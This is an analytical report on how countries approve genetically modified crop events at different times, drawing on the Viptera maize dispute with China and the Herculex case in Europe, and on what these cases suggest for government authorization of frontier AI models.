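# Staggered national approval of genetically modified crops and what it predicts for AI model authorization

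## How countries approve new crop traits and new AI models

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants with DNA inserted by scientists to add a trait, such as resistance to an insect or tolerance of a weedkiller. Farmers have grown them commercially since 1996. Most countries forbid anyone to plant or import such a crop until a national regulator has reviewed it. The regulators work separately, so the same maize can be legal on a farm in Iowa years before it is legal in a foreign port. Governments have recently begun to make separate decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) too, particularly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. There are three decades of evidence about what happens when governments decide on the same crop at different times, but only a handful of recent cases for AI.

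Asynchronous approval is the grain trade's term for countries authorizing the same product at different times, and it also fits AI models. Authorization of a model is fragmented when several governments decide on it separately, with different tests, timetables or outcomes. A decision counts as pre-deployment authorization if the developer needs it before releasing the model, whether a statute requires it or the government can make the developer wait by other means.

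### Events, dossiers and two kinds of approval

Regulators approve a specific event, which is one insertion of foreign DNA into a plant line, rather than "GM maize" in general. The insertion happens in a single cell, and breeders raise whole plants from that cell. If a company puts the same gene into two cells, it has two events and needs two approvals. *The Impact of Asynchronous Approvals for Biotech Crops* (Kalaitzandonakes, Giddings and colleagues, 2016) reports that by 2016, nearly 200 events in 29 crops had been approved in at least one of some 40 countries.

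To get approval, the developer files a dossier of safety test results for that one event. It describes the inserted DNA and compares the plant's nutrients, toxicants and allergens with those of its conventional counterpart. Where farmers will plant the crop, the dossier also covers effects on other organisms. Testing, data collection and review together take several years.

Approval to grow a crop and approval to import it as food or feed are separate decisions. Before allowing cultivation, regulators have to consider whether the new genes will spread to wild relatives, the plant will harm insects other than the target pest, and the pest will evolve resistance. For grain imported as food or feed, they mainly consider toxicity and allergy. Many countries decide only on imports. *Low Levels of Genetically Modified Crops in International Food and Feed Trade* (Atici, 2014), a working paper for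 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that 29 countries planted GM crops commercially in 2010 and another 30 had granted approvals without planting any. Japan had approved more GM crops than any country except the United States but grew none commercially.

Farmers who are allowed to plant a genetically modified crop may still have nowhere to sell it if importing countries have not approved it, because much of the harvest is exported. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues put world soybean imports at about a third of world production and maize imports at roughly 12%.

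### Why the dates differ

Each country decides separately whether to approve a new crop trait. The developer must file in every country where it might sell the seed and every country where the grain might end up, although it has no control over where traders send the grain. Each regulator follows its own procedures and timetable. Suppose a developer files in two countries on the same day, and the exporting country takes two years to approve the trait while the importing country takes five. For three years, farmers in the exporting country can lawfully grow grain that the importing country must refuse.

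Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues add that review times in important jurisdictions had lengthened by 2016, despite twenty years of experience with the crops. The US Department of Agriculture paid for their study, and American exporters have an interest in faster approval abroad. The study's account of how filing works is uncontroversial, but its complaint about slow reviews reflects the exporters' side of the trade.

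Some gaps between countries' approvals never close because nobody applies for the missing approval. The European Commission's *The global pipeline of new GM crops* (2009) predicted more such gaps as public and private breeders in Asia developed crops for their domestic markets and did not plan to seek approval in Europe. A faster European regulator would not close these gaps, because it would have no application to review. Approvals can also lapse, and Argentina complained to FAO about importing countries that authorize an event for a limited period, such as ten years.

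Regulators also disagree about what counts as a new product. Breeders combine events by ordinary crossing, and the trade calls the result a stack. The Netherlands told FAO that the European Union requires separate authorization for stacks, while the United States and Canada do not. Five events in one crop, for example, can form 26 stacks of two or more events, so the EU regulator may face 26 further applications that U.S. and Canadian regulators would not.

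Countries also run different tests. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food-standards body run jointly by FAO and the World Health Organization, has published a common guideline for assessing food from GM plants. When FAO asked governments in 2013 how they assessed such food, 9% said they followed only international guidelines, a third followed regional or private ones, and 24% made no assessment. The Codex guideline has existed for years, but it is not in general use, and countries still reach different decisions.

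### How grain mixes

Staggered approval can block a shipment because grain travels in bulk, which mixes approved and unapproved events. Farmers unload their trucks into the receiving pit of a grain elevator, a storage site where conveyors lift the grain into tall bins. The operator sorts by crop, grade and moisture, but kernels of approved and unapproved events look alike, so they go into the same bin. Some kernels and dust also stay behind in the truck, pit and conveyors and mix with later loads. Trains or barges carry the grain to an export terminal, which blends it again to meet the buyer's grade and loads it onto a ship. The ship's hold may also contain residue from an earlier cargo.

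For example, a 60,000-tonne cargo would fill 2,400 trucks carrying 25 tonnes each. If an importer tolerates 0.1% of an unapproved event, two or three truckloads of it anywhere in the chain would use up the allowance.

GM and conventional crops begin to mix before the harvest. In its reply to FAO, France cited a 2006 report by the Commission's research centre and listed the main routes into conventional seed: GM seed already present in the breeding stock, pollen from neighbouring fields, shared planting and harvesting machines, and shared containers for drying, storage and transport. Different crops can also contaminate each other. In the autumn of 2009, European ports quarantined several cargoes of American soybeans because inspectors had found dust in them from maize that Europe had not yet approved.

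Grain traders have always accepted some foreign matter, such as weed seeds and stones, and write tolerances for it into their contracts. This arrangement fails when the law sets the tolerance at zero, which *The global pipeline of new GM crops* calls impossible to meet in bulk trade. The paper also notes that the official test takes place only in the port of destination. By then the seller cannot cancel the shipment, and sending it elsewhere is expensive.

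### Traces, tolerances and the FAO survey of 2013

Low-level presence means traces of an event that at least one country has approved but the importing country has not. Adventitious presence means unintended traces of an event that no country has approved, typically one that escaped from a field trial, though older texts use the term more loosely. If every country approved events at the same time, low-level presence would disappear, but escapes from field trials would continue. Under zero tolerance, any detectable trace of an unapproved event makes the shipment illegal, so in practice the limit is the smallest amount the laboratory can detect.

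The best overview of how governments handle traces of genetically modified crops is the survey that Atici analysed. The FAO sent it to 193 members in early 2013 and evaluated 64 replies.

| Question to governments | Yes | No | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance for unauthorized GM crops? | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Any threshold for traces? | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| Laboratory able to detect or quantify GM material to the Codex standard? | 33% | 20% | 47% |
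| Traces found in imports in the past ten years? | 37% | 55% | 8% |

The first two rows overlap because European Union members could answer yes to both questions. Since July 2011, the EU has allowed 0.1% in animal feed while keeping a zero limit for food and seed. The last column of the laboratory row includes 14% of governments that were still building capacity and 11% that had partial capacity.

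More than twice as many governments had a zero-tolerance rule as had a fully capable laboratory to enforce it. Countries that do not test will not find traces, so the number of governments that reported them, 24, probably depends more on how many tested than on how many were exposed. Germany, which tests a great deal, accounted for 45 of the 55 reported incidents with linseed. Jamaica replied that it ran no tests and that incidents would therefore not be an issue. Iran listed millions of tonnes of Argentine and Brazilian maize and soy imported between 2005 and 2012, and wrote "Not managed" under the heading for how it had dealt with them.

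Another weakness of the sample is that governments chose whether to reply. Nearly half of the European governments did, compared with a quarter of the African ones. China, Mexico and South Korea, three of the four largest maize importers in 2010, are not on the list of respondents. FAO also asked about low-level and adventitious presence together, so the totals don't separate incidents that arose from a gap between two approvals from those that didn't.

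When governments were asked what made traces of GM crops a risk to trade, 56% rated differing national policies as very important, 49% the unintentional movement of GM crops, and 48% the different timing of approvals. Timing was therefore only part of the problem in their view. Two countries that decide on the same day still have a dispute if one approves a crop and the other rejects it, or if they tolerate different amounts.

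### Hosted models, open-weight models and four kinds of control

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training. How the developer releases those numbers determines what a government can do afterwards. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and answers requests sent over the internet, so the provider can cut off a single user or an entire country. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, and anyone can download, copy and run them. A government cannot recall those copies by giving the developer an order. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the American government's plan for reviewing new models would exempt lower-cost open ones. Developers can also use a model in their own work without releasing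 it to customers, which is called internal deployment. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this use.

People use "approval" to mean at least four kinds of government control over an AI model, and whether the comparison with crops works depends on which kind they mean.

Three American states have disclosure laws, which require a developer to publish how it manages risk and to report serious incidents, but let it decide whether and when to release a model. Under California's S.B. 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as the model for the later laws in New York and Illinois.

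Government experts can test an AI model before its developer releases it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has agreements to do this with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government learns what the model can do, but a bad result does not in itself bar the model's release.

Under a power to withdraw, the developer launches a model without prior approval, and an authority can later restrict it or order it off the market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has had this power under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, and can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

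A crop developer needs the regulator's approval before selling a new trait. Among the AI regimes, China's filing system comes closest to this, since a provider must file a generative AI service with the authorities before opening it to the public there.

The American federal framework is hard to classify. The executive order behind it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for voluntary access and creates no authority for mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the outcome a de facto licensing system.

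| Regime | Main control | Status in December 2026 | Pre-deployment authorization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review framework | Testing before release | Operating, voluntary on paper | Not in law; in effect, disputed |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure duties and power to withdraw | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No |
| China's filing system | Permission to release | In force | Yes, for services open to the public in China |
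| California S.B. 53 | Disclosure duties | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Disclosure duties and outside audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No |

The three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, traces how lawmakers settled on this approach. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains such a provision. Lawmakers in California and New York also considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. Illinois kept the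 requirement, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, dates the first audits to 2028. The start dates for New York and Illinois come from *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), published by the trade outlet The Paypers.

The AI Act is also not a formal authorization system, though a company that expects an order to withdraw may delay a launch much as if it needed a permit. The accord that six large AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is not an authorization system either. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its next step, hiring outside safety auditors, is due on 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

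Almost all of these laws require the developer to write a safety framework, assess its model's dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and publish at least a redacted account. They differ over which models and harms they cover. The American state bills count events as "catastrophic" only if they are on the scale of 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, whereas the EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. CSIS finds that the EU rules also cover more models. A model can therefore be subject to the European rules but not to a state's. Crop regulators similarly came to share a method of assessment while still making separate decisions.

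### When a crop finding carries over

A finding about crops applies to AI models only if the mechanism behind it also exists for AI. Similarity alone is not enough, since almost any two regulated products are similar in some way.

Grain shipments get blocked because kernels mix in shared bins, a laboratory can detect the unapproved trait, and an official can refuse the cargo. With a hosted model, the provider either accepts or blocks a request from a user in Paris, and no trace of an unapproved model gets into an approved model's answers. What the grain trade learned about thresholds for trace amounts is therefore of little use for hosted models. Delays from filing many separate applications, however, require only one developer and several governments that can hold up a release and work on different timetables. The delays in crop approval are relevant evidence wherever governments have that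 power over AI models.

Open-weight models are the closest counterpart to seed that farmers save and replant, because users of either can make more without going back to the developer. The comparison needs more care for regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to develop, launch or buy something to avoid a stricter regulator. A plant breeder needs local permission for a field trial, so a strict country can drive away research as well as sales. But none of the six regimes in the table requires permission to train a model.

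## Viptera maize and China: selling before the buyer has approved

In August 2010 the Swiss seed company Syngenta launched Agrisure Viptera, an insect-resistant maize, in the United States. It contained event MIR162, which makes the plant produce a protein toxic to several maize pests. The United States and several countries that import American maize had approved the event, but China had not. From November 2013 China refused cargoes that contained it. In 2016 Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues called this the largest trade disruption that asynchronous approval had caused. Syngenta agreed to pay $1.51 billion to settle the lawsuits that followed.

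### From launch to approval

*The Legal and International Trade Implications of Regulatory Lags* (Phillipson and Smyth, 2016) lists nine countries and territories that approved imports of Viptera maize, including Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan. Syngenta had also applied to China and hoped for an answer by March 2012. Some delay was certain because China does not accept an application until another country has approved the crop.

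China was a small customer when Syngenta chose its launch date, but China's imports of American maize grew by 500% in 2011. Bunge, a grain company with 66 elevators in the United States, signed several large contracts that spring to supply China. In July it stopped accepting Viptera at all its facilities, while the other major grain companies kept accepting it. Syngenta sued Bunge in August, arguing that a federally licensed warehouse had to treat all growers fairly, and asked the court to suspend the policy. The court refused, and an appeals court upheld that decision but told the lower court to reconsider a separate claim about misleading statements. The companies settled in December 2014 on confidential terms.

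Chinese inspectors detected MIR162 in American cargoes in mid-November 2013, and China began rejecting them under its zero-tolerance rule, as European ports had done with American feed some years earlier. The trait had probably been arriving for a while. China had accepted the grain until then, according to a Reuters report that GMWatch republished as *China's ban on GMO corn costs US up to $2.9 billion* (2014). A market analyst told the broadcaster VOA that when China needed maize in the past, it "kind of looked the other way".

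By this time exporters could not easily avoid the trait. The American grain trade's main association reported in *Legal Obligations and Potential Market Impacts Associated with Biotech-Enhanced Seeds Producing Grain* (National Grain and Feed Association, 2014) that private tests had shown a significant risk of finding traces of MIR162 even in maize from fields where nobody had planted it.

In January 2014 the association and a sister group of exporters asked Syngenta to suspend sales of Viptera and of a newer product, Duracade. Duracade combined MIR162 with a second event, 5307, which neither China nor the European Union had approved. Syngenta launched it in the United States that spring anyway. In Canada, however, the company stopped the launch and ordered the seed back. It told customers this was because the approvals in China and Europe were missing, so it was evidently aware of the risk.

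China approved MIR162 in December 2014, more than four years after Syngenta applied. Event 5307 had to wait until the autumn of 2017.

### How much grain China turned away

Published figures for the rejected grain range from about 0.9 million to 3.3 million tonnes, mainly because they count different things.

| Who counted | Tonnes | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, as reported in April 2014 | 908,800 | Maize rejected |
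| National Grain and Feed Association, April 2014 | 1.45 million | Maize rejected since mid-November 2013 |
| Chinese business press, cited by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues | More than 1.25 million | Maize and distillers' grains rejected during 2014 |
| National Grain and Feed Association, May 2014 | 3.327 million | Maize rejected or diverted, plus sales cancelled or deferred, up to March 2014 |

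Distillers' grains are what remains of maize after an ethanol plant ferments it, and farmers feed them to livestock. The largest figure includes sales that never became shipments, so it measures the disruption to trade rather than the grain stopped in port.

Exporters also lost sales they had expected to make later in the season. The US Department of Agriculture had projected that China would import 7 million tonnes of maize, nearly all of it American. Exporters had shipped only 1.23 million tonnes when the market closed.

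### Four estimates of the loss

The association's estimate of $1 billion to $2.9 billion is the most often quoted. It came from a model that forecasts the average American maize price from the stocks left at the end of the season. Grain that China does not buy adds to those stocks, which lowers the predicted price. The association estimated that the price fell by 11 cents a bushel, a loss of $1.144 billion for maize growers over nine months. It added $375 million for soybean farmers, because some soybean cargoes also contained traces of Viptera, and $202 million for sellers of distillers' grains. With another $225 million for exporters, the estimated losses total about $1.95 billion, the middle of the association's range.

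| Estimate | Result | Method | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Grain and Feed Association (2014) | $1 billion to $2.9 billion across the US grain sector | Price forecast from end-of-season stocks | The grain trade's own association |
| Farmers' claim in court (2017) | $5.77 billion for US farmers | Expert evidence prepared for the lawsuits | The side seeking damages |
| Schmitz (2018) | $29.7 million for Canadian growers | Ontario maize prices compared with Saskatchewan feed barley | An academic economist |
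| Han and Garcia (2015, 2016) | No dollar figure; prices shifted before the ban | US maize prices compared with sorghum | Economists at the University of Illinois |

The American totals are large because they apply a small price change to almost the whole harvest. As an illustration, dividing $1.144 billion by 11 cents a bushel gives 10.4 billion bushels, about 80 times the 131 million bushels of disrupted trade. An error of a few cents in the price effect therefore changes the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

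*Impact of the Chinese embargo against MIR162 corn on Canadian corn producers* (Schmitz 2018) is based on prices that farmers actually received. Canadian farmers also grew Viptera, and China's embargo covered all of North America. Schmitz compared weekly prices in Ontario for maize and feed barley, which livestock farmers can use in place of maize. If the two prices normally move together and maize falls behind during the embargo, the gap measures the embargo's effect. Schmitz found a drop of 1.24%. The VOA analyst put the American price at $4.20 to $4.30 a bushel when the rejections began, so the same percentage drop would be about 5 cents, roughly half the 11 cents that the grain association estimated for the United States. The Canadian result may not hold in the United States, but it suggests that the association's estimate is somewhat high.

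Han and Garcia (2015), in *Relative Impact of StarLink and MIR162*, used the same idea with American maize and sorghum, another feed grain, and daily prices from January 1989 to April 2015. In simplified form their model is

log(maize price ÷ sorghum price) = α + u

where α is the normal gap between the two prices and u is temporary noise. An event that hurts only maize should shift α. The authors did not assume that the shift came when China closed its market. They used a statistical test that searches all possible dates for the most likely break, and it picked September 2013, two months before the first rejections.

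Several other things happened around that date. In early September traders were expecting a large American maize crop, and on 12 September USDA raised its forecast. Drought had reduced the sorghum crop, which kept sorghum expensive. In October news leaked that the US Environmental Protection Agency planned to require fuel companies to use less ethanol, and ethanol plants are among the largest buyers of maize. In the 2015 paper Han and Garcia still thought that the ban had prolonged the slump, but their 2016 paper, *GMO Contamination Price Effects in the U.S. Corn Market*, attributes the downturn mainly to domestic supply and demand.

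Sorghum is an imperfect benchmark because the ban affected it too. Chinese feed mills that could not buy American maize bought American sorghum, which pushed sorghum prices up. The price gap between the two would have widened even if maize prices had not fallen, so the method probably overstates the harm to maize. That makes the paper's scepticism about the ban more convincing. Schmitz's comparison with barley has the same weakness to whatever extent China switched to barley.

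### China's maize surplus

While China was rejecting American maize, it was building up a large surplus of its own grain. The authorities had raised the support price for maize every year from 2009 to 2013, as Han and Garcia explain in their 2015 paper, and this left Chinese maize much more expensive than imports. In 2014 the state bought 125 million tonnes of domestic grain, about a fifth of the harvest, to keep prices from falling. In early 2015, just after the ban ended, an official put reserves of maize, wheat and rice at more than half a year's consumption, which was far more than the country could store.

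High support prices also made Chinese companies want more imports. Most Chinese maize grows in the north while much of the pig farming is in the south, and Agricultural Policy Review's *Of Maize and Markets* estimates that transport added roughly 15% to the cost of north-eastern maize. Feed mills in the south could save money by importing, but each cargo left more domestic grain in the state's stores. Keeping out American maize helped the government run those stocks down. Han and Garcia think this was probably part of the motive for keeping it out, and Syngenta argued the same in public, though nobody has produced a Chinese document to prove it.

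Sorghum replaced much of the lost maize trade. American sorghum exports to China passed 4 million tonnes in 2014 and overtook maize exports. Some of the demand that maize growers lost went to other American farmers, and the grain association's list of losses does not include sorghum growers' gains.

Trade after December 2014 gives further reason to doubt that the missing approval explains everything. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues report that China resumed buying American distillers' grains, but that American maize exports to China had "all but ceased". If MIR162 had been the only obstacle, maize exports should have recovered too. AgMRC's *U.S. Corn Exports to China*, from an American agricultural marketing centre, attributes the decline up to the 2015/16 season to China's non-tariff trade barriers, including its zero-tolerance policy. According to the same source, Chinese maize then became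 cheap enough to compete with imports.

China had tolerated the same trait while it needed maize. Most plausibly, it refused the grain because of the surplus and used the approval gap as a lawful ground. A pending application therefore gives an importing government some leverage, since it can enforce the rule when that suits its other policies. A developer who watches only the regulator's timetable may misjudge the risk.

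### Suing the seller of a lawful seed

The lawsuits began in 2014. The exporter Cargill claimed losses of more than $90 million, and a smaller exporter, Trans Coastal, claimed about $41 million. Thousands of farmers also sued, and most of those in the main class actions had never bought Viptera. They said Syngenta had driven down the price of their maize by selling the seed to their neighbours.

A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The farmers argued that Syngenta owed every maize grower reasonable care in deciding when, how and how widely to sell a new trait. American courts had allowed claims over GM contamination before, but farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, notes that those cases involved crops without full approval in the United States. MIR162 was fully approved there and lacked only foreign approval.

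The farmers' *Consolidated Fourth Amended Class Action Master Complaint* alleged that Syngenta did not wait for China because its patent on the trait was running down, and each year of waiting meant a year less of monopoly profit. It also alleged that Syngenta had filed a faulty application in China and had misled farmers about when approval would come. These allegations came from plaintiffs seeking money, and the jury could find for them without accepting every one.

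Syngenta argued that it had obeyed the law. It had approval from American regulators and from "the major export markets at the time", and it called its Chinese application timely, accurate and complete. A company representative quoted in AgWeb's *Farmers Sue Syngenta Over Viptera* said that under the farmers' theory an American seed might need approval from every country, even Syria or Iran. The complaint referred only to "significant" export markets, but the objection still has some merit, because no statute defines which markets are significant or sets the date on which a company must decide.

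In September 2015 the federal judge in Kansas handling the combined cases let the negligence claims go ahead. He rejected Syngenta's arguments that it owed no duty and that a plaintiff cannot usually sue in negligence over purely financial harm, and he later dismissed its attempt to pass the blame to grain handlers. Before the trial, according to a legal commentary on *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litig.* (2017), he threw out the claims under the federal law on false advertising, along with any negligence claim based on misleading statements, a failure to warn or a duty to recall the seed. The case that went to the jury was largely about Syngenta's decision to launch the seed.

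The first trial covered more than 7,000 Kansas growers who had not bought the seed. The jury found Syngenta negligent in the timing, scope and manner of its launch, as Tidgren reported in *Jury Awards $217.7 Million to Kansas Corn Farmers in First Syngenta Trial*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Judgment* (2017) confirms the $217.7 million award and decides every other claim in Syngenta's favor. The jury awarded no punitive damages.

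Syngenta said it would appeal. Three months later, with a second class trial under way in Minnesota, it agreed to settle with growers, grain elevators and ethanol plants across the country. In December 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas approved the $1.51 billion settlement and awarded a third of it, $503.3 million, to the lawyers (*Memorandum and Order*, 2018). The class had more than 650,000 members, and 52% of them filed claims. Dividing the remaining money equally would give each claimant about $3,000 before other costs, although an ethanol plant would receive far more than a small farm.

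The size of the settlement is a poor guide to the true loss. The farmers had claimed $5.77 billion nationally, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Says Syngenta Must Pay Kansas Farmers $217.7M in GMO Corn Case* (2017). Their lawyers also told the court that Kansas grew roughly a tenth of American maize. At that share, the $217.7 million Kansas verdict would imply a national loss of only about $2.2 billion. The verdict would match the $5.77 billion claim only if Kansas's share was nearer 4%.

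The case also left open whether the law requires a seed company to wait for a big importer's approval before selling. In approving the $1.51 billion settlement, the judge called the facts "very close" and wrote that a reasonable jury could have awarded the farmers nothing. He described the question of duty as novel, and at least one other trial court had dismissed claims against Syngenta because it saw no such duty. Because the parties settled, no appeals court ruled on the question.

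### Launches that waited

Most large developers were already choosing to hold back a new event until all the major import markets for that crop had approved it, a practice the industry calls launch stewardship. CropLife International, the industry's global association, publishes a policy on it. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues think the practice has at least partly worked, because it seems to have limited the number of incidents even as the gaps between approvals grew.

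The hard part is deciding which markets are major. In 2010, it was easy to leave China off the list. China imported only 2.7 million tonnes of maize in 2012, but in 2014 USDA forecast that it would become the world's largest importer by 2020. A developer has to guess which countries will be buying the harvest several years after launch, and by then it can no longer remove the trait from the grain supply.

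Soybean developers have no such doubt about China. USDA projected that the United States would export 48% of its 2013 crop and that nearly two-thirds of those exports, or close to a third of the harvest, would go to China. Monsanto, then the largest seed company, therefore waited for China's approval. Brazil approved its insect-resistant Intacta soybean in 2010, but Monsanto held off the full launch until China cleared imports in June 2013. It did much the same in the United States with its Xtend soybeans. USDA cleared them in January 2015, and Monsanto launched them in 2016, after China approved them that February.

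Argentina made a foreign buyer's approval a legal condition for selling HB4 wheat, which the Argentine company Bioceres developed with a sunflower gene that helps it tolerate drought. In October 2020, Argentina became the first country to approve a GM wheat for farmers to grow, but it barred commercial sale until Brazil, its main wheat customer, agreed to import HB4. Brazil cleared flour made from the wheat in November 2021, and Argentina lifted the restriction in May 2022. Because sale depended on Brazil's decision, Argentine farmers could not buy the seed on the open market until a year and a half after their own regulators had finished the safety review.

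### How one buyer sets the launch date

If a developer waits for approval in every important market, the slowest market determines the launch date for all of them. For crops that China buys in quantity, the slowest has often been China. China could begin its review only after another country had finished one, and the National Grain and Feed Association wrote in 2014 that the Chinese review normally took at least two more years. MIR162 took over four. Event 5307 took at least as long, counting from its American approval in 2013. An industry-commissioned study, summarised in ISAAA's *Report Shows Costs of Chinese Delays on Biotech Crop Approvals* (2018), also found China considerably slower than other countries. All of this evidence is from before 2019, and Chinese reviews may have become faster or slower since.

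Whether waiting is worth it depends on who bears the cost. For Duracade, the grain association compared the gain from launching in 2014 with the loss if China stayed closed to American maize for another season. It put the gain at $64.9 million, counting both the extra maize and the profits of Syngenta and its seed dealers, and the loss at $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion, with a midpoint of $2.3 billion. As a rough illustration using the midpoint, an early launch would benefit the sector as a whole only if the chance of it keeping the market closed was below about 3%. If the association overstated the loss tenfold, the break-even chance would still be less than 30%.

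Syngenta stood to collect part of the $64.9 million, while farmers and exporters would have borne almost all of the loss. The company also declined to accept liability if Duracade turned up in an export cargo. Its grower agreement made farmers responsible for keeping the grain out of markets that had not approved it, and it told grain handlers that they were solely liable for their own risks. An early launch could therefore be profitable for the developer even when the sector as a whole could expect to lose money. The lawsuits weakened this incentive by making Syngenta pay for some of the harm.

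Delaying approval also costs money. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues cite a model in which a three-year delay to new herbicide-tolerant soybeans costs $20 billion over ten years, split about evenly between producers and consumers. Farmers in the model spend more on weed control, and everyone pays slightly more for soybeans. The figure depends on assumptions about harvests that never happened, and it comes from researchers who favour faster approvals. But such losses are real, and they are spread across so many people that nobody sues over them. For this reason, Phillipson and Smyth expected the Syngenta litigation to make developers slower to launch. A company can lose a billion dollars in court if it launches too early, but it mostly just loses sales if it waits too long.

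China could delay a soybean launch in Brazil or the United States only because a developer that sold the seed there could not keep the harvest out of Chinese ports. Syngenta tried to keep its Duracade maize out by arranging for one grain company, Gavilon, to take the harvest from farmers who had no other buyer and send it to markets that allowed it. The grain association replied that pollen drift and the mixing of grain made it "virtually impossible" to keep out every trace. But providers of hosted AI models can keep markets separate, and some have held models back from the EU and the UK. A slow regulator can therefore delay a model for its own users without delaying the launch elsewhere.

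## Herculex maize in Europe and the measured cost to trade

Europe went through a dispute like the one over Viptera several years before China did. In 2006 American farmers began planting Herculex, a maize that resists rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat the plant's roots. The United States had approved its event, DAS-59122-7, but the European Union had not. In 2007 the European Commission's *Economic Impact of Unapproved GMOs on EU Feed Imports and Livestock Production* explained that this was a new kind of case, because most cargoes Europe had previously blocked contained events that had entered the grain by accident and that the exporting country had not approved either. Herculex was an ordinary commercial crop in the United States.

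### The collapse of the gluten feed trade

Europe bought very little American maize grain, about 25,000 tonnes in 2006, but it bought a lot of corn gluten feed, a livestock feed that mills make from the kernel after extracting its starch. In 2006 cargoes of gluten feed containing Herculex arrived in Europe, despite coordinated efforts on both sides of the Atlantic to keep it out. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues report that the trade fell from 200,000–250,000 tonnes a month to near zero for much of the next two years. The Commission put 2007 imports of American gluten feed and distillers' grains a little higher, at 25–30% of their 2005 level.

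The Commission expected traders to stop shipping rather than risk a cargo failing its test on arrival, even if ports did not reject every cargo and no government closed the border.

The trade had already been shrinking for years, as the Commission's import figures show.

| Year | Gluten feed from the US (million tonnes) | Distillers' grains from the US (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.77 | 0.67 |
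| 2002 | 4.11 | 0.77 |
| 2004 | 3.27 | 0.65 |
| 2005 | 2.59 | 0.74 |
| 2006 (estimate) | 2.49 | 0.61 |

Europe's gluten feed imports fell by 46% between 2000 and 2005, before American farmers grew Herculex commercially. If they had kept falling in a straight line, Europe would have bought about 1.7 million tonnes in 2007, or roughly 145,000 a month. The loss due to Herculex would then be about a third smaller than a comparison with 2005 suggests. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues found that the trade later returned to its historical level only in Ireland, but some of that lasting loss would probably have happened anyway.

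The trade also stayed low for longer than the EU's review of Herculex was supposed to take. The application was filed in January 2005, and the Commission expected to authorize the event by the end of 2007. It warned that authorization would probably not fully restore imports, because seed companies had decided to sell further new events in the United States before the main export markets approved them. *Food and feed chain dossier* (July 2009), an industry paper, still described imports of American gluten feed as close to zero. A market can stay closed for years if new unapproved events keep arriving before the regulator has cleared the earlier ones.

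Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues cite an estimate that the disruption cost European livestock farmers as much as €1.6 billion, which looks high. If Europe had lost all its American gluten feed and distillers' grains for two years, about 6.7 million tonnes at the 2005 import rate, the estimate would imply an extra cost of around €240 per missing tonne, on top of the price of the original feed. In the 2009 dossier, soybean meal, which is much richer in protein, cost only €315 a tonne in total. Either the €1.6 billion includes price rises for other feeds or it is too large.

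The trade magazine All About Feed carried another estimate, which attributed 17% of a €15 billion rise in feed costs, or about €2.6 billion, to the zero-tolerance policy. By that estimate, most of the rise had other causes.

The Commission concluded that losing American maize products would do little harm to European livestock farming as a whole, because farmers could switch to other cereals and feeds. It was more worried about Spain, Portugal, Ireland, the UK and the Netherlands, which imported much of the gluten feed by sea. Hungary had maize to sell, but industry sources put the cost of moving it to Spain at €60 a tonne.

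### Maize dust in soybean cargoes

Soybeans were a bigger worry. In 2006 the EU imported the equivalent of 34 million tonnes of soybean meal, almost three times its own output of meal from all oilseeds. The Commission calculated that European farmers could replace at most 10–20% of this by growing more oilseeds and protein crops.

In June 2009 maize dust in American soy shipments was found to contain traces of two maize events, MON88017 and MIR604. The United States had approved both events, but the EU had approved neither. By mid-July European ports were refusing American soybean meal, and more cargoes of beans and meal tested positive in August and September. Roïz (2014), who worked for FEDIOL, the association of Europe's oilseed crushers, puts the total refused at hundreds of thousands of tonnes in *Limits of the current EU regulatory framework on GMOs*. Europe had almost stopped buying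 American maize by then, but the gap in maize approvals still disrupted its imports of soy, which it could not do without.

American soybeans were hard to replace in 2009. Europe normally relies on them from the autumn until March, then switches to the new South American harvest. But the forecast for Argentina's crop had dropped from 52 million to 33 million tonnes within a few months, China was buying heavily, and Europe's own stocks were low. The dossier estimated that Europe would need 7.5 million tonnes of American soybeans between mid-September and March, about twice what it had bought from the United States in the whole of 2008.

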